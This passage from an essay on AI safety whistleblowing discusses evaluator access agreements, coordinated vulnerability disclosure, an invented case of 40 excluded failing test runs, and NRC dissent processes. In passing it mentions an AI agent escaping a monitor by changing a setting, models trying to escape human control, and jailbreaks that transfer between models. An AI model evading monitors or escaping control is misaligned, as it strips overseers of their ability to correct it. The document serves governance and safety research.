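OpenAI made narrower agreements. In October it disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research had assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

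| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed subject for each evaluator, such as METR's study of one large training run |
| Access | Close to that of an employee | Selected models, data, records and staff |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | The company's Slack, and anything outside the agreed scope |
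| Publication | Free to publish findings, subject to redactions | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's commitment. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so the later phases will show who is right. It has already agreed with Transluce to seek a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

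Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. So if an employee tells Apollo only that 40 runs are missing, OpenAI could keep that claim out of the report. Apollo can verify the claim if the employee also says which log to request, within the agreed scope.

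Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged information could cause a similar problem. If the company's lawyers handle a safety complaint, METR may never see their discussion of it. Anthropic could reduce the risk by having engineers record the facts of a defect separately from any legal advice about it.

Excluding model architecture is commercially reasonable, but Korbak and Balesni were worried specifically about architecture. An evaluator who can't see how a model is built may still measure how much of its reasoning it writes down, but would find it harder to tell staff whether the next design will make things worse.

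Redactions can also weaken a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

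Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this may not be enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement, and other experts need the evidence to check that judgement. In METR's assessment, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A missing-run total is easier to report because anyone who sees the logs should reach roughly the same number.

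Companies have some reason to fear leaks through evaluators, since each extra organisation with access to a secret is another place it can be stolen from. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security.

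These agreements help employees only if they know the rules. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except for the excluded categories, which is the kind of instruction Korbak wants. A company could also name someone to answer "May I show them this?" in writing within a day. If Balesni had such an answer from OpenAI, he and the company could now compare it with what he sent.

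### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Evaluator agreements settle who may see a problem. Computer security has a convention for when the public should hear about one, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually works like this:

1. Somebody finds a flaw in a program and privately tells its maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The finder sets a deadline or agrees one with the maker. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and makers work together, allows 45.
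3. The maker fixes the flaw and sends users an update.
4. The finder publishes the details. If the maker met the deadline, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update.

If the maker misses the deadline, the finder can publish anyway. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days.

Notifying the maker privately and setting a deadline for publication gives it both time to repair the defect and a reason to do so. Without a deadline, the maker can postpone the repair indefinitely. Immediate publication gives criminals time to exploit the defect before it is repaired. OpenAI's process for AI safety concerns includes private notice but no deadline, so the company loses nothing by reviewing a report slowly.

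In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after it reports a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. An AI company could do something similar internally by giving directors a list of every open safety report with its date and deadline. They would see when a report was going unresolved without seeing any dangerous prompts.

### Where the analogy with software flaws fails

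People who find software flaws are often outsiders with no duty to the maker, but an employee has signed a confidentiality agreement and depends on the company for a salary. A message such as "fix this within a week or I publish" could get the employee fired, and a court may see it as a threat. A deadline works better if the company sets it in its own policy before anyone has a complaint.

Secrecy before a fix is also less useful for some safety defects. It makes sense when an AI agent could escape a monitor by changing one setting, because publishing the setting would help an attacker. But an attacker can't harm customers by knowing that a test report omits 40 runs. Keeping the omission secret for 90 days would protect the launch while customers relied on the wrong number.

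Other defects never become safe to publish in full. Once a software maker fixes a security hole, the details mostly help other engineers. But retraining an AI model to refuse a dangerous request may not stop a reworded prompt, and it doesn't change the copies of an openly released model on other people's computers. If the model gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions would still work after the developer fixed the model. The employee should describe such a defect publicly only in general terms, even years later.

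A jailbreak found in one company's model may work on its competitors' models too. Telling only one company leaves the others exposed. An outside researcher can write to all of them, but an employee may need permission to warn a competitor, and the warning could reveal what their own company is building.

Outsiders also find AI defects harder to verify than ordinary software flaws. Anyone with a copy of a program can test a published flaw, and the maker can't plausibly deny it for long. But only the company can open the logs of the 40 runs. If the employee goes public after a deadline, the company can deny the claim, and readers can't check who is right. An evaluator with access to the logs could settle the matter, so a deadline and evaluator access work better together than either does alone.

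Finally, 90 days is the wrong deadline for most defects found before a launch. Project Zero looks for flaws in software that people already use, so its 90 days start when it tells the maker. In the invented case, the harm begins when the model goes on sale in five days. The deadline for explaining the missing runs should be early enough for somebody to postpone the launch.

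## How to write, keep and follow up a report

A deadline works only if the recipient can see at once what they have to do by then. In the invented case, the recipient is preparing for Friday's launch and may have a hundred other messages about it. If the report first mentions the missing runs in its fourth paragraph, the recipient may never learn of them.

### What to put in and what to leave out

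After reading a good report, the recipient can answer seven questions:

1. What does the reporter want me to do, and by when?
2. Which decision does the defect affect?
3. What did the reporter see, when, and in which version of the model and the test? A company may test several versions before a launch, and a fault in one may not exist in the next.
4. How can somebody else see the same thing? A file name and a filter are often enough.
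5. What is the reporter inferring, and what don't they know? That 40 runs are missing from the total is an observation. That the model fails more than 2.2% of the time is an inference.
6. What harm could follow?
7. Who has already heard about it, and what is the reference number?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a standard form for employees who dispute one of its positions. NRC (2023) tells them to propose alternatives, to rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and to say what expertise a reviewer needs. Stating the expertise would help with the missing runs, because the reviewer has to be able to read machine logs but needn't know much about the model.

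Vague reports are easy to drop. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

Reporters should leave out guesses about motive, which nobody can check, and adjectives such as "alarming", which are less informative than a count such as "40 of 400". They should also leave out secrets the reader doesn't need. For harmful prompts, a link that only people with permission can open is safer than a copy.

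The NRC asks its staff to use job titles instead of names, and to send allegations of misconduct separately to its inspector general. Employees at AI companies could do the same. If one document reports both the missing runs and a manager's order to drop them, the recipient may hand everything to investigators, who could spend weeks on the manager while nobody checks the logs.

### The report on the missing runs

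This version is ready to send on Tuesday morning, after the employee has spoken to the colleague:

> To: Head of launch review
>
> Subject: Safety test for Friday's launch leaves out 40 failing runs
>
> Please have someone check the machine logs for these 40 runs by noon on Wednesday 3 March. Until then, please use a failure rate of 12%, not 2.2%, for the launch decision.
>
> On Monday 1 March I compared version 3 of the test report with the results file for release candidate 2. The report counts only 360 of the file's 400 runs. The other 40 all failed and are labelled "infrastructure error". They are in the results file for batch 118, under the filter "excluded".
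>
> The evaluation team believes these runs were crashes, but nobody has checked them one by one. The test software may score a crash as a failure. I haven't seen the machine logs, but they should show whether each run crashed before the model answered. If all 40 were crashes, the model gave a harmful answer in 8 of 360 runs (2.2%). If none were, it did so in 48 of 400 (12%).
>
> I raised this with the evaluation team on Monday and logged it as report 212. If nobody has started the check by Wednesday noon, I'll take it to Compliance.

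An employee who is afraid of causing trouble might write this instead:

> Subject: A few evaluation follow-ups
>
> Great work getting the tests finished, everyone! There's some housekeeping to do when things calm down. The chart labels need updating, there's a small discrepancy in the run totals, and the appendix still uses the old template. None of this should hold anything up.

Nothing in this message about the runs is false, and its author could later claim to have reported the problem. But no reader could guess from it that the failure rate may be five times higher than the published one.

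An angry employee might post this in a channel with 200 members:

> Subject: Sam is hiding failures
>
> Sam deleted 40 failures to push this launch through. The real failure rate is 12% and leadership has been lied to. I've attached the prompts so you can all see how dangerous this is.

Sam didn't delete anything, since the runs are still in the results file. The 12% figure is only the highest possible rate. If some of the runs turn out to be crashes, Sam can truthfully say the accusation was wrong, and people will argue about that while the launch goes ahead. The author has also sent harmful prompts to 200 people.

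### From Monday to Friday

On Monday morning the employee notices the gap and asks the colleague about it privately. The colleague says the runs probably crashed because the servers had trouble that night, but admits to not having opened every log, so it's still unclear how many crashed. That afternoon the employee logs the defect in the company's issue tracker, and the colleague adds an explanation to the entry.

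At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the employee sends the report to the head of launch review, who can postpone the launch, and copies the head of the evaluation team.

By noon on Wednesday, nobody has replied. The employee phones the head of launch review, in case the message went unread, and gets no answer. They then forward the original report to Compliance and to the executive above the head of launch review, adding only that the launch is two days away and that nobody has responded. The executive assigns an engineer from the infrastructure team.

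On Thursday the engineer opens the logs. In 29 of the 40 runs, the machine crashed before the model answered. The other 11 contain complete, harmful answers. The failure rate is therefore 19 of 371 runs, or 5.1%. This exceeds the 3% limit that the launch committee set before the test, so the committee postpones the launch.

On Friday the head of launch review closes the report in writing:

> We closed report 212 on 5 March. We found 29 crashes and 11 genuine failures in the logs. The corrected failure rate is 5.1%, above our limit of 3%, so we have postponed the launch and will repeat the 29 crashed runs. From today, a second person must approve every exclusion. If you disagree, you can appeal to the board's safety committee by 12 March.

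Even if all 40 runs had been crashes, the company would owe the employee a written answer saying who checked the logs and what they found. The report would also have been worth making, because on Monday nobody knew whether they were all crashes.

If everyone had stayed silent until Thursday evening, the employee would have had good reason to go to a public authority. A lawyer can help the employee decide what to send, but may be hard to find the night before a launch, so the employee should call one on Wednesday, when the first deadline passes.

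### What the reporter should keep

The reporter should keep a record of what they reported, to whom and when. Most of this record belongs in the company's approved systems, where investigators can find it and a court is more likely to trust it. After a conversation, the reporter can send a short message such as "Thanks for talking. As I understood it, someone will check the logs by Wednesday." The other person can then correct any misunderstanding.

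An employee who loses their job also loses access to the company's systems, often within minutes, so it makes sense to keep a private list of dates, reference numbers and recipients, with no confidential content. A lawyer can use an entry such as "1 March, filed report 212, told head of evaluation" to work out which records to demand, and the entry reveals almost nothing about the model.

Copying a report is risky because it may count as misconduct unless the law protects the employee. That protection can depend on what the employee took, how they got it and whom they showed it to, so they should see a lawyer before they copy, forward or photograph anything. They also shouldn't secretly record conversations. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording.

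### What the company should keep

A company should log every report, including those made in conversation and those that turn out to be wrong. Otherwise it can't tell whether three engineers have separately complained about the same test.

The NRC's rules for written dissent are a good model. Each accepted case gets a number that appears on every later document, and only named people can open the file while the case is pending. The employee receives copies of the records, including those on follow-up work. If that work runs late, the responsible director must explain the delay and set a new date. The agency keeps case files for 30 years, even if the employee withdraws the dissent. Deleting AI safety reports after two or three years would be unwise, even though AI models go out of use much sooner than reactors. General Motors, for example, took more than a decade to recall its faulty switches.

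Evidence can disappear before the report does, because many computer systems automatically overwrite old logs. In the invented case, somebody should save the machine logs and lock the results file on Monday. Locking the file also protects the colleague, because nobody can later accuse them of changing it.

When the company rejects a report, it should record who decided, why, what they checked and what new evidence would reopen the question, not just that it considered the report and disagreed.

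### Disappearing messages, lawyers and the fear of liability

Disappearing messages improve security but destroy evidence, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals showed. A sensible compromise is to let casual messages disappear but keep everything about a safety defect in secure storage.

Companies that expect a lawsuit or an investigation issue a "legal hold", an order that forbids employees from deleting any relevant records. OpenAI treats failing to keep records under such a hold as misconduct. Companies can also break this duty. In 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats in a lawsuit brought by Epic Games and others. Many of the chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting. Donato later told the jury it could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

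Companies can also withhold evidence by claiming attorney-client privilege, but the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A company may be able to withhold its lawyer's opinion of the 40 runs, but describing the runs to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. Copying a lawyer into an engineering report doesn't automatically make it privileged either. In 2024 another federal judge, Amit Mehta, criticised Google for training employees to add lawyers to sensitive messages. Google had at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, but handed them over after a second review.

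Both practices come from a reasonable fear that written warnings will end up in court. If the model hurts somebody, report 212 would prove that the company knew about the missing runs before the launch. A careless sentence such as "we're lying to customers" could cost millions even if it was an exaggeration. General Motors responded to this risk by giving its engineers a list of words to avoid.

A company can reduce the risk that written reports will be used against it by teaching engineers to separate what they saw from what they suspect. Discouraging written reports protects the company only if the defect never hurts anyone. A report followed by a prompt check and a written answer is also good evidence that the company acted responsibly. The record does the most damage when it shows that managers received a clear warning and did nothing. Managers can avoid this by checking the logs when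 a report arrives.

### What a manager who receives a report must do

The head of launch review may think the report is wrong, but can't know until somebody has checked. They should first find out whether a decision is about to depend on the result in question and, if so, warn whoever can stop that decision. They should then make sure that somebody has saved the evidence.

The manager should reply the same day with a summary of the defect in their own words and ask whether it is right. If the summary understates the defect, for example by calling it "a discrepancy in the totals", the reporter can correct it before the manager passes it on. The manager should still forward the original report along with the summary.

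A manager with a personal stake in a report, such as one who ordered the exclusions or whose bonus depends on Friday's launch, should hand it to somebody else. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but makes no such promise for AI safety concerns.

The manager shouldn't try to work out who sent an anonymous report. Nor should the manager promise a named reporter complete secrecy, because an investigator may need the name and a court can demand it. It is more honest to tell the reporter who will learn their name and why.

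Reporters need time to explain what they found. The NRC lets employees work on a written dissent during office hours, and tells managers to include them in further discussions of the issue where appropriate. Including them also makes it harder to isolate them without anyone noticing. OpenAI counts deliberately isolating a person because they raised a concern as retaliation, but not "honest feedback or performance management". This kind of exception is necessary, or filing a report would excuse bad work. But a hostile manager can use it to disguise retaliation, so if a manager wants to criticize a reporter's unrelated work soon after a report, a second manager should review the criticism first.

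Finally, the manager has to give the reporter a date for an answer and keep to it. If the check takes longer, the manager should tell the reporter before that date.

### How the NRC handles written dissent

The NRC calls a formal written dissent a differing professional opinion. An employee can file one against an established technical, legal or policy position of the agency. Contractors can file too, but can't appeal. The process has these stages, with target times in working days:

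1. A programme manager screens the dissent (10 days) and may try to settle it informally (another 10).
2. The agency appoints a panel (10 days), normally of three people. The employee can suggest members, and one of the three should come from that list. No member should have authority over the employee and, where possible, none should have helped form the disputed position.
3. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and reports (75 days). The employee's motives and qualifications shouldn't affect its review.
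4. A senior official issues a decision with reasons (30 days). It has to be detailed enough for an outsider to understand its basis.
5. An employee who disagrees has 15 days to appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The target for deciding an appeal is 77 days.

OpenAI's policy on AI safety concerns has no equivalent of the panel or the appeal. The agreed summary would also take little work to copy, and it stops reviewers from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked.

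The process isn't fully independent, because the official who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed document and can overrule the panel. The programme doesn't accept anonymous dissents, although a manager can file one on behalf of an employee who wants confidentiality.

The bigger obstacle for an AI company is how long the process takes. The target for the first decision is 135 working days, or 27 weeks, and a full appeal can bring the total to about 45 weeks. The hypothetical model would launch in the first week. Employees also can't use a differing professional opinion to challenge a decision the agency hasn't yet made.

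The NRC has a "non-concurrence process", which lets employees who help write or review a draft formally object to it. A launch committee needs something similar. An engineer whose test supports the launch could refuse to approve the test report and attach a page explaining why, and the committee would have to answer it before deciding. At the time of a 2018 review, NRC managers with a "compelling reason" could sign a document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. An AI company should avoid that exception, because someone could always treat a launch date as a compelling reason.

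### What NRC staff think of it

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes from interviews, surveys and written comments. Employees who had filed a dissent mostly doubted that the processes were effective, while the officials who decided cases mostly complained about inefficiency. The agency's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow. Harrison attributed many of the biggest problems to poor interpersonal skills and weak conflict resolution, and recommended using someone like an ombudsman, a neutral person who helps the two sides reach agreement.

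Other evidence suggests that some staff were penalised for dissenting. Utility Dive reported on an internal NRC study of reprisals, which included a 2016 survey of employees who had used the differing professional opinion programme. All the respondents said they had been excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. This is a bad sign, even though there may have been only a few respondents and those with bad experiences had the most reason to answer.

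According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15% of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the programme, and 53% said their co-workers wouldn't use the non-concurrence process. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and criticises the agency. The 15% is also hard to interpret, since an employee who can settle a concern with a supervisor doesn't need a panel. In 2015, 13% said fear of reprisal would stop them disclosing a suspected violation of law, which is better evidence of fear.

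Former officials view the process more favorably. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff. A former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without differing professional opinions. Participants also complained that cases sometimes took years and that the agency had historically given trivial and serious issues the same weight. The emphasis on efficiency may be partly because most participants had been managers or commissioners, and because the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which ran the workshop, wants faster licensing of new reactors.

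The NRC responded to some of these criticisms in 2023 by adding the informal stage and a pool of experts who can quickly assess how serious a case is. An AI company that copies the process should expect the same tension between reporters, who will want a thorough review, and managers, who will want a short one. Sorting cases by urgency on the first day would help both, since it is more important for one engineer to look at a defect that affects Friday's launch immediately than for three experts to review it next month.

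Written rules may also protect AI staff less than they protect NRC staff, who have traditionally been harder to dismiss than at-will employees. If trained civil servants with a formal right to dissent still feared for their careers, AI companies shouldn't assume publishing a policy is enough.

### Measuring whether the system works

AIWI recommends that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters are. Time to closure and the share of reports that investigators substantiate are also useful. Every one of these figures can mislead:

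| Measure | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Whether people use the system | It can rise because there are more defects or because people trust the system more |
| Share anonymous | How far people trust the company with their names | A low share may mean that people don't trust the anonymous hotline either |
| Time to closure | Whether managers act promptly | Managers can close a report quickly without fixing anything |
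| Share substantiated | Whether reports are accurate and investigators take them seriously | A high share may mean that people report only when they are certain, which is often too late |
| Retaliation | Whether reporting is safe | Official complaints miss subtle treatment and people too frightened to complain |
| Reporter satisfaction | Whether people would report again | People who have left the company, perhaps because of how it treated them, may not get the survey |

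The average time to closure leaves out reports that are still open, which can include the most important ones. If a company closes nine reports in two days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, its average is two days. Directors should therefore also see the age of every open report and how many reports were still unanswered at launch.

The share of reports that count as substantiated depends on how the term is defined. In the invented case, 11 of the 40 runs were genuine failures and 29 were crashes, so an unfriendly investigator could call the report "partly substantiated" or even "mostly unfounded". A better measure is whether the report led anyone to correct a number, a test or a decision. Harrison recommended that the NRC track which dissents made a positive difference.

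A company can check for quiet retaliation by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of people who made reports with those of similar colleagues over the next two years. This is difficult when few people have made reports. If 15% of staff normally leave in that time, about three of 20 reporters would be expected to leave, but the chance of at least five leaving is about one in six even if nobody retaliated. The company should therefore also interview the people who left. Somebody outside management should do this work, since it requires knowing who made the reports.

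A company can also test its reporting system. With the board's approval, it could plant an obvious gap, such as 40 missing runs, in the report of a practice test that no real launch depends on. It could then see whether anyone raises the gap, how far up the warning gets, and whether the person at the top is told that 40 runs are missing.
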